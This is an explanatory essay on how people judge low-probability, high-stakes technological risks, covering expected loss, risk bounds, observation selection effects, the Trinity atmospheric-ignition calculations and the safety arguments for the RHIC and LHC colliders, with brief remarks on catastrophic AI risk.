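# Public reasoning about low-probability, high-stakes technological risks, and its lessons for catastrophic AI risk

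## What are low-probability, high-stakes technological risks, and why are they hard to judge?

A low-probability, high-stakes risk is a possible event that people judge unlikely but that would do so much harm that even a small chance of it matters. Some of these risks are natural, like the impact of a large asteroid. Others come from a technology, and someone has to decide whether to go ahead with it. In 1999, for example, Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States was preparing to collide gold nuclei at record energies in its new Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider. Some people feared that a collision would create a particle that could consume the planet. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, argued from astronomical observations that the chance was below one in fifty million over the collider's planned ten years of operation.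 The officials in charge had to decide whether that chance was low enough to proceed.

People can usually ignore a chance of one in fifty million, but *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) explains that high stakes make a rare event worth examining. The paper puts the yearly chance of a large asteroid impact at about one in a billion, yet governments spend large sums assessing the risk.

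### What the numbers mean

The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) distinguishes five meanings of "probability", two of which matter most here. A probability can be a frequency, which is the share of cases in which something happens, such as the share of throws in which a die shows six. It can also be a degree of belief, which is how confident a person is, or ought to be, given the evidence. The two give the same answer for events that repeat often, as Understanding Uncertainty's *Subjective degree of belief* explains with the example of a die thrown again and again. But there are no repeated cases of the Earth being destroyed from which to calculate a frequency, so a probability for that event can only express a degree of belief, however much physics it is based on.

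Expected loss is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) writes this as E[L] = P(E) × E[L | E], where L is the loss, E is the harmful event and E[L | E] is the average loss if the event occurs. The physicist Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, applied the same reasoning to the collider. If the true probability of catastrophe over ten years of collisions were at the limit of one in fifty million, the expected loss among the world's then about six billion people would be 0.00000002 × 6,000,000,000 = 120 lives. This figure averages the very unlikely outcome in which everybody dies with the by far most likely outcome, in which nobody does.

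Kent notes that a typical American's annual risk of dying in a shark attack is comparable to the collider risk. If all six billion people ran that risk separately, about 120 would die each year, so the expected loss is the same as the collider's. Expected loss alone doesn't distinguish 120 scattered deaths, which humanity would survive, from the death of everyone.

De Rújula, who also led a safety panel at the European physics laboratory CERN, called it "absurd" to multiply the limit by the world's population. Kent responds by asking whether the officials would have let the machine run if it were certain to kill exactly 120 people. He thinks they would not. If he is right, and if a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the certain death of the expected number of people, then the limit alone is not reassuring. De Rújula's remark doesn't make clear which of these two claims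 he would reject.

The size of the harm is also debatable. Kent considers a count that includes future people, assuming that ten billion are alive at any time, that each lives a hundred years, and that the Earth has a billion years left. That makes 10¹⁷ lives, which raises the expected loss from 120 lives to two billion at the same probability limit. Choosing between the counts requires a moral judgment about the value of humanity's future, which isn't part of the formula.

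These calculations all use the upper limit of the collider figure. Such a limit, or risk bound, is a figure that someone argues the probability does not exceed, while a risk estimate is a judgement of the probability itself. Suppose a coin lands tails a thousand times in a row. If its chance of heads were 0.3%, this would happen only about one time in twenty, so one can be fairly confident that the chance is no higher. But it could be much lower, or even zero if the coin has two tails. Kent stresses that the collider bound is likewise consistent with a true risk of exactly zero. He advises asking whether one would proceed if the probability equalled the bound. If not, the bound alone is not enough to justify proceeding, though the bound combined with a good theoretical argument might be.

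Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of two hundred events, about twenty of them should happen. We can't run this check for tiny probabilities, because testing a repeated forecast of "one in fifty million" would take hundreds of millions of comparable cases.

### Why judgement is difficult

Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from millions of earlier ones, but a new technology has no such record. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, contrasts novel hazards with asteroid impacts, whose craters geologists can date and measure. The biologists who began splicing together the DNA of different organisms in the early 1970s had no comparable evidence to help them judge their worry that they might create a deadly germ.

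When engineers have no track record to rely on, they usually try things and see what breaks. That method doesn't work when a failure could kill the engineers themselves. AI Impacts' December 2023 essay *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* points out that no experiment could test whether the first atomic bomb would set the atmosphere on fire, because a bad result would leave no survivors to observe it. Partial trials are sometimes possible, and Kent thought that cautious preliminary experiments, together with more theory, could have tightened the bounds on collider risk a good deal. But a small trial helps only if the danger grows gradually enough to be visible on a small scale.

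These risks are also hard to judge because the people who know most often have a stake in the work. Brookhaven's director convened the committee that reviewed its collider. Dar and his two co-authors belonged to the theory division of CERN, which was planning heavy-ion collisions of its own. Their stake does not make their physics wrong, and outsiders without one may not understand the physics well enough to check it. Kent objects only that such experts end up applying their personal idea of a tolerable risk, and that the public has no way to tell analysis from advocacy. People with a stake do not always play a danger down. AI Impacts observes that some experts who warn of an AI catastrophe work, or used to work, at the companies building AI.

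### What survivors can learn from their own survival

Even a long record can give a biased picture of a risk, because only those who survived can look back at it. This bias is called an observation selection effect. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) gives the textbook example of damaged aircraft. Analysts who inspect returning planes see only the damage that a plane can survive. If no returning plane has a hole in a certain place, hits there may be either rare or fatal.

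Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, applied this idea to the Earth. They argued that we can't infer that planet-killing events are very rare from the fact that life has lasted nearly four billion years, because observers on any planet, however dangerous its surroundings, must find that their own species has survived so far.

Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, quantified the effect. Let P be the chance that a huge volcanic eruption strikes during some period, and Q the chance that humans survive it. If humans exist afterwards, the probability that an eruption took place is PQ / (1 − P + PQ). With P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1, this is 1/11. Among a thousand such planets, 500 would have an eruption, and 50 of those would keep their inhabitants. The other 500 would have no eruption, so only 50 of the 550 inhabited planets would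 show signs of one. An estimate based on the inhabited planets would put the risk at about 9% when it was really 50%, which is too low by a factor of 5.5. This factor is larger for deadlier events and grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, concluded that people systematically underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that would destroy observers.

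Thomas disputes this. He argues that what a person should believe depends on the evidence they have, and that it doesn't matter that other evidence would have been impossible to collect. Long survival is itself evidence of a low rate. His model repeats the volcanic gamble over many periods, but a short run is enough to show how it works. If Q is still 0.1 and the record shows one eruption and no extinction in eleven periods, we can compare a true eruption chance of 1/2 per period with one of 1/11.

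- At a chance of 1/2, life gets through all eleven periods about once in 720 tries. At 1/11 it does so 39% of the time. Survival therefore supports the low rate by about 280 to one.
- Among the survivors, a record with exactly one eruption is about four times as common at the high rate as at the low one. This is the effect that Ćirković had noticed.

Together, the evidence supports the low rate over the high one by about 72 to one. The selection effect cancels out, so this is exactly as strongly as one head in eleven coin tosses would support a 1/11 chance of heads over a 1/2 chance.

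The bias is real for aircraft because of how the analysts obtained their sample. Thomas imagines a man who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and finds that none has had a fatal heart attack. The man learns nothing about the diet. He would have learned a lot if he had picked ten young people at random and watched all ten reach a hundred. Thomas thinks humanity's position is like the second study, because a Martian who had watched the Earth all along would have the same evidence and could reason from it in the ordinary way. He admits it is controversial to assume, as he does, that people should match their beliefs to known chances even when the chance events affect how many observers there are. Still, the arithmetic is hard to fault, and it is a strong reason not to disregard the record of survival altogether.

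Tegmark and Bostrom tried to correct the bias in the record by using the Earth's formation date. If catastrophes were frequent, they reasoned, most civilisations would live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed late, so they concluded that sterilising events must strike a habitable planet less than about once in a billion years. Kent pointed out in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* that this inference fails if the danger begins only once a planet exists. Early and late planets then have the same chance of reaching any given age, so the formation date carries no information about the danger. A safer way to avoid the bias is to study things whose destruction would leave the observer alive, as Dar and colleagues did when they used the rate at which distant stars explode.

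The dispute matters less for most new technologies than its prominence suggests. Tegmark and Bostrom say that their limit does not cover disasters that become possible only after somebody invents something. Whichever side is right about natural risks such as volcanoes, four billion years without engineered germs are no evidence of how dangerous those germs would be.

### Three kinds of case

Public debate tends to run together three rather different problems.

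One kind of risk is a one-off physical possibility, which depends on the laws of nature. Before the first atomic test in 1945, American physicists had to work out whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the air. Later, people feared that particle colliders might create "strangelets", hypothetical lumps of an unusual form of matter that might convert everything they touched into more of the same. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, list four conditions that would all have to hold before strangelets posed a danger, and give reasons to doubt each. Theory can nearly rule out a possibility like this, so the remaining risk is mostly argument failure, the chance that the reasoning contains a mistake.

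Recurring accident risks are different because analysts can study past failures. In laboratories that do gain-of-function research, here meaning experiments that may make a pathogen more transmissible or more virulent, people make mistakes and equipment fails. Analysts can combine the probabilities of these failures to estimate the probability of an accident, a method engineers call probabilistic risk assessment. Regulators can then set numerical limits. Kent cites the British rule for nuclear waste sites, under which the yearly risk of serious harm to the most exposed people must stay below one in 100,000, and operators must keep looking for improvements until it falls below one in a million.

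Other risks are contested and have no agreed theory. Some scientists want to prevent the creation of mirror bacteria, hypothetical bacteria built from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses. Advanced AI is another example. AI Impacts pointed out that researchers had no agreed method for calculating the risk of extinction from AI, whereas the bomb physicists could draw on a well-developed science. People who give different figures may also be answering different questions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that estimates can differ because they assume different things about safeguards, misuse or the chances of recovery.

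Real cases can fall into more than one of these categories. It may be possible to model the chance that a modified virus escapes from a laboratory, while its spread afterwards remains in dispute. Cases can also change category over time. The risk from gene-splicing was contested in the 1970s, but decades of mostly safe experiments have made it far better understood. It is a mistake to apply the standards for one kind of risk to another without noticing. Asking for accident statistics makes sense for a laboratory but not for the ignition of the atmosphere, because the first accident would be the catastrophe itself.

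### How to recognise good judgement when nothing happens

A reckless gamble with a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster ends without disaster 999 times out of 1,000. So when a feared event doesn't happen, that is very weak evidence either that the people who allowed the work judged well or that those who urged caution judged badly. In 1974, a committee chaired by the biochemist Paul Berg asked for a pause in some gene-splicing experiments. AI Impacts quotes him as saying in 2007 that the scientists had overestimated the risks, but that it was sensible to be prudent when they had no data. Berg was judging the decision by what its makers could have known, which is the right test.

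That test applies first to the reasons behind a judgment. A sound case has explicit assumptions that others can challenge, a defined period and outcome, and a clear distinction between bounds and estimates. The judge's record on related questions also matters. Although nobody can score a forecast of human extinction, we can score forecasts of laboratory accidents or of next year's technical advances, and there is little reason to trust the other forecasts of someone who does badly on those. Doing well on them is only modest evidence of skill at judging extinction risk, because someone who can tell 10% from 30% may not be able to tell one in a million from one in a billion.

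Openness to correction is easier to observe. The biologists lifted their pause under strict guidelines in 1975, then relaxed many of the rules over the following decades as evidence of safety came in. Rules that could not be changed in response to new evidence would have been worse, even if they had started at the right level of strictness.

The last requirement is a fair procedure. Kent wants acceptable limits agreed well before an experiment needs approval, with experts who have no stake in the experiment joining the debate. Otherwise the threshold can shift to match the calculated risk. Jaffe and colleagues explicitly decline to say what probability of catastrophe would be acceptable. They were right to, because physicists have no special authority over how much risk other people should bear, but this left officials at Brookhaven with a number and no agreed standard for judging it.

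## Did scientists think the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere?

In the summer of 1942, a few of the physicists planning the bomb thought it might ignite the atmosphere. By the first test, codenamed Trinity, in the New Mexico desert in July 1945, those who had studied the question had concluded that it would not. Popular accounts often confuse this order, and many repeat a figure for the risk, three in a million, that no known calculation supports.

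### From Berkeley to Trinity

The worry grew out of an idea for a bigger bomb. An atomic bomb works by fission, which splits heavy nuclei such as those of uranium. In 1941 the physicist Enrico Fermi suggested that the heat of a fission explosion might start fusion, which joins light nuclei, in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. His colleague Edward Teller took up the idea and wondered whether a bomb could also make the nitrogen in the air fuse.

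Teller raised this possibility at a meeting of theorists in Berkeley, California, which *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) dates to July 1942. Hans Bethe, who later led the theory division at the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, was there and found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculation. "I didn't believe it from the first minute," he said in a 1982 interview quoted by Nautilus. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's future director, took the matter more seriously. He travelled by train to see Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory and was a leading expert on how very hot gases lose energy as radiation. Bethe said he would not have bothered to make the trip. According to Wiescher and Langanke's *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (2024), Oppenheimer and Compton discussed the question at Compton's holiday home in Michigan and decided that it needed more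 work.

Emil Konopinski, who had also been at Berkeley, worked on the problem at Los Alamos after the laboratory opened in 1943. Time's *The Work of Many Men* reports that Teller later credited him with proving that a fusion reaction could not spread through the air or the sea. The laboratory's official history also places the calculation early in the project and gives one result, that air would fail to sustain the reaction by a factor of 60 at about a hundred times the temperature deuterium needs to start burning. Later references mention a 1943 report by Konopinski and Teller.

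The full analysis that survives is a different document, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (Los Alamos report LA-602), by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. It is dated 14 August 1946, thirteen months after Trinity. Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire* (2023) wrongly dates the report to about six months before the test. Jason Matheny, then director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, incorrectly wrote in a comment posted by the center that physicists did the calculations only after the test.

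In October 1945, after the Trinity test but before the 1946 report, Teller wrote to Fermi that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because "our conclusions were based at that time on longer extrapolations from known facts". So the physicists had reached conclusions before the test, though on thinner evidence than they had later. (Teller was arguing that the hydrogen bomb would be safe, which gave him a reason to exaggerate the contrast.) It remains unclear how much of the 1946 argument already existed in that form in July 1945.

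By the day of the test, the danger had become a joke, and Fermi reportedly took bets on whether the bomb would destroy only New Mexico or the whole world. Matheny mentions "one account" in which Fermi put the chance as high as 10%, but he doesn't identify the account, and the bets are poor evidence of what Fermi believed. Still, when James Conant, a senior government scientist, watched the explosion, the flash lasted so much longer than he expected that for an instant he thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

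### Why the air would not burn

A fire spreads only if each newly heated piece of fuel releases more energy than it loses. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller applied the same test to air. For each temperature, they compared the energy fusion would supply with the energy the hot air would radiate away. They called the ratio of energy lost to energy gained the "safety factor", and the reaction dies out if this ratio stays above 1.

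They began with the gain. Nitrogen was the main concern because it makes up most of the air and its nuclei are less stable than those of oxygen. Two nitrogen nuclei can fuse and break up into a magnesium nucleus and a helium nucleus, also called an alpha particle. This releases 17.7 million electron volts (MeV), a unit that physicists use for the energy of single particles. Per nitrogen nucleus, the energy gained each second is

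G = ½ × N × ⟨σv⟩ × 17.7 MeV,

where N is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre, σ is the effective target area that one nucleus presents to another, v is their relative speed, and the brackets stand for an average over all collisions. The half is there because each reaction uses up two nuclei.

Nobody had measured σ for nitrogen, so the three physicists deliberately overestimated the danger wherever they were unsure. They set σ equal to the full geometric size of the nuclei, as if every pair that touched would fuse. They also assumed that every fusion released the whole 17.7 MeV, although some fusions release less.

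Energy is lost through the electrons, which move freely at these temperatures and gain energy when fast nuclei collide with them. The electrons then give off X-rays as the nuclei deflect them. Air is transparent to this radiation, so the energy escapes and can't heat more nitrogen.

Energy loss exceeded energy gain at every temperature, but the margin shrank as the air got hotter, and just above 10 MeV the safety factor fell to about 1.6. The authors found this "disquieting", as Wiescher notes in *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics*. But that factor already includes all the exaggerations, and it applies only at a temperature of more than a hundred billion degrees. Wiescher and Langanke say that a nuclear explosion heats the air to a few million degrees.

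A bomb would also have had to heat a very large volume. The alpha particles from the reaction travel about 57 metres through air before they stop, so most of their energy would escape from a smaller fireball. "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" calculated that heating a sphere of that radius to 10 MeV would take the complete fission of about 1.5 million kilograms of bomb material, even if all the energy went into the air. It estimated that at most 1% would. Trinity released as much energy as about 20,000 tons of TNT, which takes the fission of little more than one kilogram. The bomb was therefore too weak by a factor of over a hundred million.

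Other reactions have heavier products that stop within about 7 metres, so the sphere that must be heated is much smaller. By the same arithmetic, a bomb would still have to fission hundreds of tonnes of material to heat that sphere, and these reactions release less energy to sustain the burning. Hydrogen from clouds of steam over the oceans was also considered and found to be less dangerous than nitrogen.

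Wiescher and Langanke read the report as leaving open a danger from much larger bombs, because its summary says that only such bombs could reach the critical temperature. But the next sentence rejects that danger too. In a large enough fireball, escaping X-rays would collide with hot electrons, and the electrons would, on average, lose still more energy. The report concludes that this extra loss would make a chain reaction in air impossible even with bombs of the required size.

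Later work supported the report's conclusion. In the early 1950s, Alexander Zucker and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse and found that they do so less often than the report had assumed. For security reasons, nobody told the experimenters directly why the government wanted the measurements. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory, calculated that a bomb could ignite the oceans only if they contained twenty times as much deuterium as they do and the bomb were about 400,000 times as powerful as the largest ever exploded.

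### What the authors still doubted

The last page of the 1946 report is less confident than its summary. The argument about extra losses assumed that the burning would advance as a simple flat front, and the authors conceded a "distant probability" that it might keep itself going in some more complicated way. They concluded that it was "unreasonable to expect" the nitrogen reaction to spread, but thought further work highly desirable because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. They also warned that even a reaction that stopped after a few hundred metres might do catastrophic damage worldwide through shock and radioactive contamination.

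Wiescher and Langanke argue correctly that, without measured fusion rates, nobody could call ignition impossible before Trinity. The missing measurements mattered less because the theorists had assumed a rate close to the highest that theory allowed. An overlooked process would have been more serious. The Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test of 1954 was far more powerful than expected because its designers had left a reaction out of their calculations. The safety factor doesn't measure this risk of argument failure.

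### "Three in a million"

The best-known figure for the risk comes from an interview Compton gave to the novelist Pearl Buck, which she published in *The American Weekly* in 1959. In the passage quoted by AI Impacts, Buck wrote that Compton would not have proceeded if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than "approximately three in one million", and that calculation had proved the figures "slightly less".

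In 2025, press reports about a proposed "Compton constant" for AI gave the number as "one in three million". Buck had reported three in a million, or about one in 333,000, so the newer figure makes the risk nine times smaller.

According to Buck, Compton set a limit and a calculation came out just below it. The second claim is very doubtful. Kent points out that Konopinski and his co-authors gave no estimate of the probability of catastrophe and no results from which anyone could derive one. A safety factor of 1.6 compares two amounts of energy, and no rule converts it into a probability.

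Bethe rejected the figure of three in a million. After the physicist H. C. Dudley repeated it in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1975, Bethe replied there that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible", as quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. When Kent asked him about the figure in 2000, Bethe answered through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Bethe was defending work he had been responsible for, and "simply impossible" is stronger than what Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wrote. But he is right that the known physics does not support a figure that high.

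The limit is more believable because a person can choose one without calculating anything. Kent thinks Compton probably did say what Buck reported, since he could easily have corrected her and never did. AI Impacts adds that Compton lived another three years and was still lecturing in the month before his death. His silence is only modest evidence. Even if he told Buck about the limit in 1959, he may not have had it in mind during the war. If he did apply it, he was willing to accept an expected loss of up to about 7,000 lives among the 2.3 billion people then alive, not counting future generations.

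### Careful analysis or a secret gamble?

The episode is arguably a good model of how scientists should handle such a fear. Teller's colleagues checked his idea rather than dismissing him for raising it, consulted an outside expert on the most important part of the physics, and gave the calculation to a capable theorist. Teller then put his name to the report that refuted his worry. He and his coauthors erred toward overestimating the danger, and they admitted what they could not rule out.

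The other reading is that a handful of people made a decision for all of humanity without telling anyone. AI Impacts thinks a fairly small number of scientists and officials assessed the risk and decided what to do about it. One of the scientists later complained that the question had ended up in a document sent to Washington, and that officials kept asking about it afterwards. In Germany the question reached Hitler, according to a recollection by his armaments minister, Albert Speer, quoted in Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. Speer recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not promise him that a chain reaction would stay under control, and that Hitler disliked the prospect of ruling a "glowing star". But Germany had mostly given up on a bomb by 1942, largely for logistical reasons.

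Secrecy was hard to avoid in wartime, since a public debate would have revealed the bomb. That excuse weakened after the war. In early 1946, before the first underwater nuclear test, the physicist Percy Bridgman wrote to Bethe that the case for running even a slight risk of such a catastrophe looked very weak to an outsider. Bridgman, who admitted he was no expert in nuclear physics, mainly feared that the public would turn against science if it learned that physicists had been careless. Bethe discussed the question in a magazine article that March, but the government kept the full analysis classified until 1979.

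The two readings are compatible, because one concerns the physics and the other concerns who had a say. The scientists judged the physics well, given what they could have known. Their procedure is harder to praise, because nobody outside the project could check the argument and there is no sign that anyone wrote down beforehand how small the danger had to be for the test to go ahead. The procedure was also never seriously tried, because the physics gave a clear answer. At Los Alamos, every month of delay was counted as a loss to the war, so the scientists would have been under great pressure to go ahead even if the calculation had been less reassuring. The main evidence that they would have stopped is Compton's remark to Buck, fourteen years after the test, that it would have been better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind.

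## How did physicists decide that particle colliders were safe?

Unlike the bomb physicists, who settled their question in secret, the physicists who assessed particle colliders had to answer a worried public. In July 1999 *Scientific American* printed a letter asking whether Brookhaven's new Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) might make a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible, but he also mentioned strangelets. He compared them to "ice-9", a fictional substance that freezes an ocean on contact, and Dar and colleagues think this comparison may have set off the alarm. Wilczek called a strangelet disaster "not plausible", but according to *The Black Hole Case* (2009) questions about the collider's safety still spread through the media. Brookhaven's director asked the physicists Wit Busza, Robert Jaffe, Jack Sandweiss and Wilczek for a report. They finished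 it by the end of September and saw no reason to delay the machine.

Physicists were almost certainly right that RHIC was safe. But their first report badly misdescribed part of its evidence, and their confidence that no foreseeable collider could make a black hole lasted only two years.

### The feared mechanisms

The most far-reaching fear was vacuum decay. Physicists think of empty space as a medium that can exist in different states, somewhat like water, which can be liquid or solid. Some have speculated that our vacuum is not in its most stable state, and that a violent enough disturbance could tip it into a more stable one. The change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

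The original letter raised the fear that a collision might create a tiny black hole, which might sink into the Earth and grow by absorbing matter. Jaffe and colleagues compared the strength of gravity in a RHIC collision with the strength needed to form a black hole, and found that it was too weak by a factor of at least 10²².

The committee spent most of its effort on strangelets. A strangelet is a small lump of matter containing many strange quarks as well as the lighter up and down quarks found in ordinary nuclei. Such matter might conceivably be more stable than ordinary nuclei. Most calculations give strangelets a positive charge, which would make them harmless because they would repel other nuclei, gather electrons and sit in the surrounding material like unusual atoms.

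A negative strangelet would attract nuclei instead. After absorbing one it would become positive, but it could then capture electrons until it was negative again and absorb the next. Dar and colleagues describe how it might sink to the centre of the Earth and go on growing until only a ball about 100 metres in radius remained. Kent lists five conditions for this disaster:

1. Strange matter is stable.
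2. Negatively charged strangelets are stable too.
3. RHIC's gold collisions can produce one.
4. The strangelet survives the further collisions that slow it down in the surrounding matter.
5. It then fuses with one nucleus after another in a runaway reaction.

Physicists generally find the theoretical arguments against the first three convincing. If those three did hold, Kent thinks the last two would be plausible.

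The case against production is especially strong. Strangelets are cold and dense, while the collisions are extremely hot, so making one would be like making an ice cube in a furnace. Jaffe and colleagues also made a rough calculation from experiments at lower energies. In those experiments, each additional proton or neutron that joined a clump made the clump about 50 times rarer, and the committee took each strange quark to make it 5 times rarer still. A typical dangerous strangelet would have the mass of 20 protons and contain 22 strange quarks. Clumps of two particles are common, so the calculation adds 18 more:

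0.02¹⁸ × 0.2²² ≈ 10⁻⁴⁶ per collision.

RHIC's planners expected about 2 × 10¹¹ gold collisions over ten years, which makes the total chance about 2 × 10⁻³⁵. By design, the model overestimates the chance in one respect, because it assumes that any such clump turns into a strangelet. But it also extrapolates a measured pattern far beyond the clumps anyone has observed. The committee thought such arguments were enough to rule out the danger, but others wanted evidence that depended less on theory.

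### Nature's own collisions

Physicists found that evidence in cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, mostly atomic nuclei. Some carry far more energy than any collider can produce. Physicists argued that if high-energy collisions could destroy planets, cosmic rays would have done so long ago.

Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, estimated how many times cosmic rays had already produced collisions like those planned for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which CERN started up that year. About 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the energy of an LHC collision have struck the Earth since it formed. CERN expected the LHC's two main detectors to record about 10¹⁷ collisions each, so the Earth has already undergone the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes. The Sun has 10,000 times the Earth's surface area, and the visible universe has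 roughly 10²² stars, which brings the total to the equivalent of about 10³¹ LHC programmes.

The cosmic-ray argument is strongest for vacuum decay. In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees estimated how many natural collisions happened early enough that a bubble of new vacuum started by one of them would have reached us by now. For collisions between iron nuclei at RHIC's energies, the total is about 10⁴⁷. Jaffe and colleagues divided the number of collisions planned at RHIC by that total and got an upper bound on the risk of 2 × 10⁻³⁶. Gold-like nuclei are about 100,000 times rarer than iron in cosmic rays, so collisions between two of them are about 10¹⁰ times rarer, and the bound for gold is 2 × 10⁻²⁶.

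The argument has a serious gap when applied to strangelets and black holes. When a cosmic ray strikes a planet, whatever it creates flies onward at nearly the speed of light, much as wreckage slides forward when a moving car hits a parked one. A collider brings two beams together head-on and can leave its products almost at rest, like the wreckage of two equal cars that meet head-on.

Dar and colleagues noted that a strangelet slower than about a tenth of the speed of light has a fair chance of surviving a collision with a nucleus, but a much faster one would almost certainly break apart before it could stop. A fast black hole without electric charge could pass straight through the Earth. The Earth's survival under cosmic rays therefore doesn't prove that slow strangelets or black holes are harmless.

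The kind of nucleus also matters. The atmosphere shields the Earth, so cosmic rays mostly hit light nuclei such as nitrogen, which are a poor substitute for the gold nuclei in RHIC's beams. Our survival is also problematic evidence because of the observation selection effect. The physicists who calculated bounds for RHIC avoided both problems by using evidence from elsewhere in space.

### The Moon and the supernovae

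Jaffe and colleagues calculated how many relevant collisions have happened on the Moon in five billion years. They chose the Moon because it has no atmosphere, its surface contains iron, and people would still be here to notice if it had turned into strange matter. They expected strangelets to form mostly among the fragments of the original nuclei, so some made on the Moon would be slow enough to survive. To be cautious, they still assumed that a strangelet made there was a million times less likely to survive than one made at RHIC.

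Suppose each collision has a chance *p* of making a dangerous strangelet. If 10²⁸ collisions on the Moon were similar to RHIC's, and only a millionth of their strangelets survived, we would expect 10²² × *p* disasters there. None has happened, so the committee took *p* to be below 10⁻²². Multiplying by RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions gives an upper bound of 2 × 10⁻¹¹ on the chance of disaster over the ten years. The result depends heavily on which natural collisions count as similar to RHIC's.

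| Lunar collisions taken as similar to RHIC's | Number in five billion years | Bound on the chance of disaster at RHIC |
|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, at a lower energy | 10²⁸ | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Iron on iron, at RHIC's energy | 2 × 10²² | 10⁻⁵ |
| Gold-like nuclei on iron, at a lower energy | 10²³ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Gold-like nuclei on iron, at RHIC's energy | 2 × 10¹⁷ | none |

The committee preferred the strongest bound because theory suggests that strangelets form more easily at lower energies, and because it considered iron a reasonable substitute for gold. These beliefs are sensible, but the bound is only as reliable as they are, and the collisions most like RHIC's give no assurance of safety.

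Dar and his co-authors looked for a natural version of a collider. Occasionally two cosmic rays of nearly equal energy meet almost head-on in space, and anything they create can be slow. They counted only collisions at or above RHIC's energy between lead nuclei, which closely resemble the gold nuclei that RHIC collides.

- A slow strangelet would come to rest in the thin gas between the stars, and some of that gas later collapses into new stars. Over ten billion years, the gas that forms a star like the Sun would collect about 10¹⁶ × *p* strangelets.
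- A strangelet inside a star would convert it to strange matter and release even more energy than a supernova, the explosion of a dying star.
- A galaxy of 25 billion stars would then have about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ × *p* of these explosions a year. Astronomers see fewer than five supernovae per thousand years in a typical galaxy, and they would have noticed if a new kind had added half as many again.
- So *p* must be below about 10⁻¹⁹, which makes the chance of disaster over RHIC's ten years less than 2 × 10⁻⁸, or one in fifty million.

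The bound could weaken to 2 × 10⁻⁶ if the conversion of a star were too slow for anyone to recognise as an explosion.

This argument closes the speed gap but leaves another, because a strangelet might last long enough to destroy the Earth and still decay long before the surrounding gas became a star. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, estimated that the supernova argument does not cover strangelets with lifetimes from about a millionth of a second to a million years. He also questioned the assumption that strangelets survive collisions at up to a tenth of the speed of light. The bound varies with the cube of that speed limit, so if the true limit were ten times lower, the bound would be a thousand times weaker.

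The two arguments partly compensate for each other's weaknesses. The supernova bound does not rule out short-lived strangelets, but these would still have had time to destroy the Moon. Dar's group had shown that the lunar bound would fail if strangelets formed only at rest relative to the collision as a whole, an assumption that Jaffe and his colleagues called "bizarre". But Kent pointed out that the lunar bound could also fail for a simpler reason, if gold produces strangelets much more readily than iron does. Neither bound would then rule out short-lived strangelets. No one had a reason to think this was the case, but neither group had shown that the chance of it was below one in fifty million.

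### A "comfortable margin" of one in 10,000

The lunar bounds in the table come from the committee's revised paper of 2000. In the first version, from 1999, all three were ten times weaker. The bound on the risk from iron collisions at RHIC's energy was therefore one in 10,000, yet the committee wrote that it left "a comfortable margin of error" and described cosmic-ray collisions as "ample reassurance". Kent objected that no sane person would try to reassure the public with such a figure. If the risk had been as high as that bound allowed, the expected number of deaths would have been 600,000, out of the six billion people then alive.

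Dar and his co-authors made a similar mistake when they wrote that RHIC could run safely for 500 million years. At 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, that is 10¹⁹ collisions. If *p* were at their limit of 10⁻¹⁹, the machine would make one killer strangelet on average in that time, and the chance of making at least one would be about 63%. The bound supports only the much weaker claim that an early disaster is unlikely.

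In a note added in 2015, Kent guessed at the mistake that led good physicists to call a risk of one in 10,000 comfortable. If a disaster at RHIC were nearly certain, the same physics would have produced about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and the Moon's chance of surviving would be about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. The Moon's survival therefore rules out near-certain disaster, which is easy to mistake for overwhelming evidence of safety. But if the chance of disaster at RHIC were one in 10,000, the expected number of dangerous strangelets on the Moon would be one, and the Moon would survive with probability e⁻¹, or 37%. Its survival is therefore hardly any evidence against a risk of that size.

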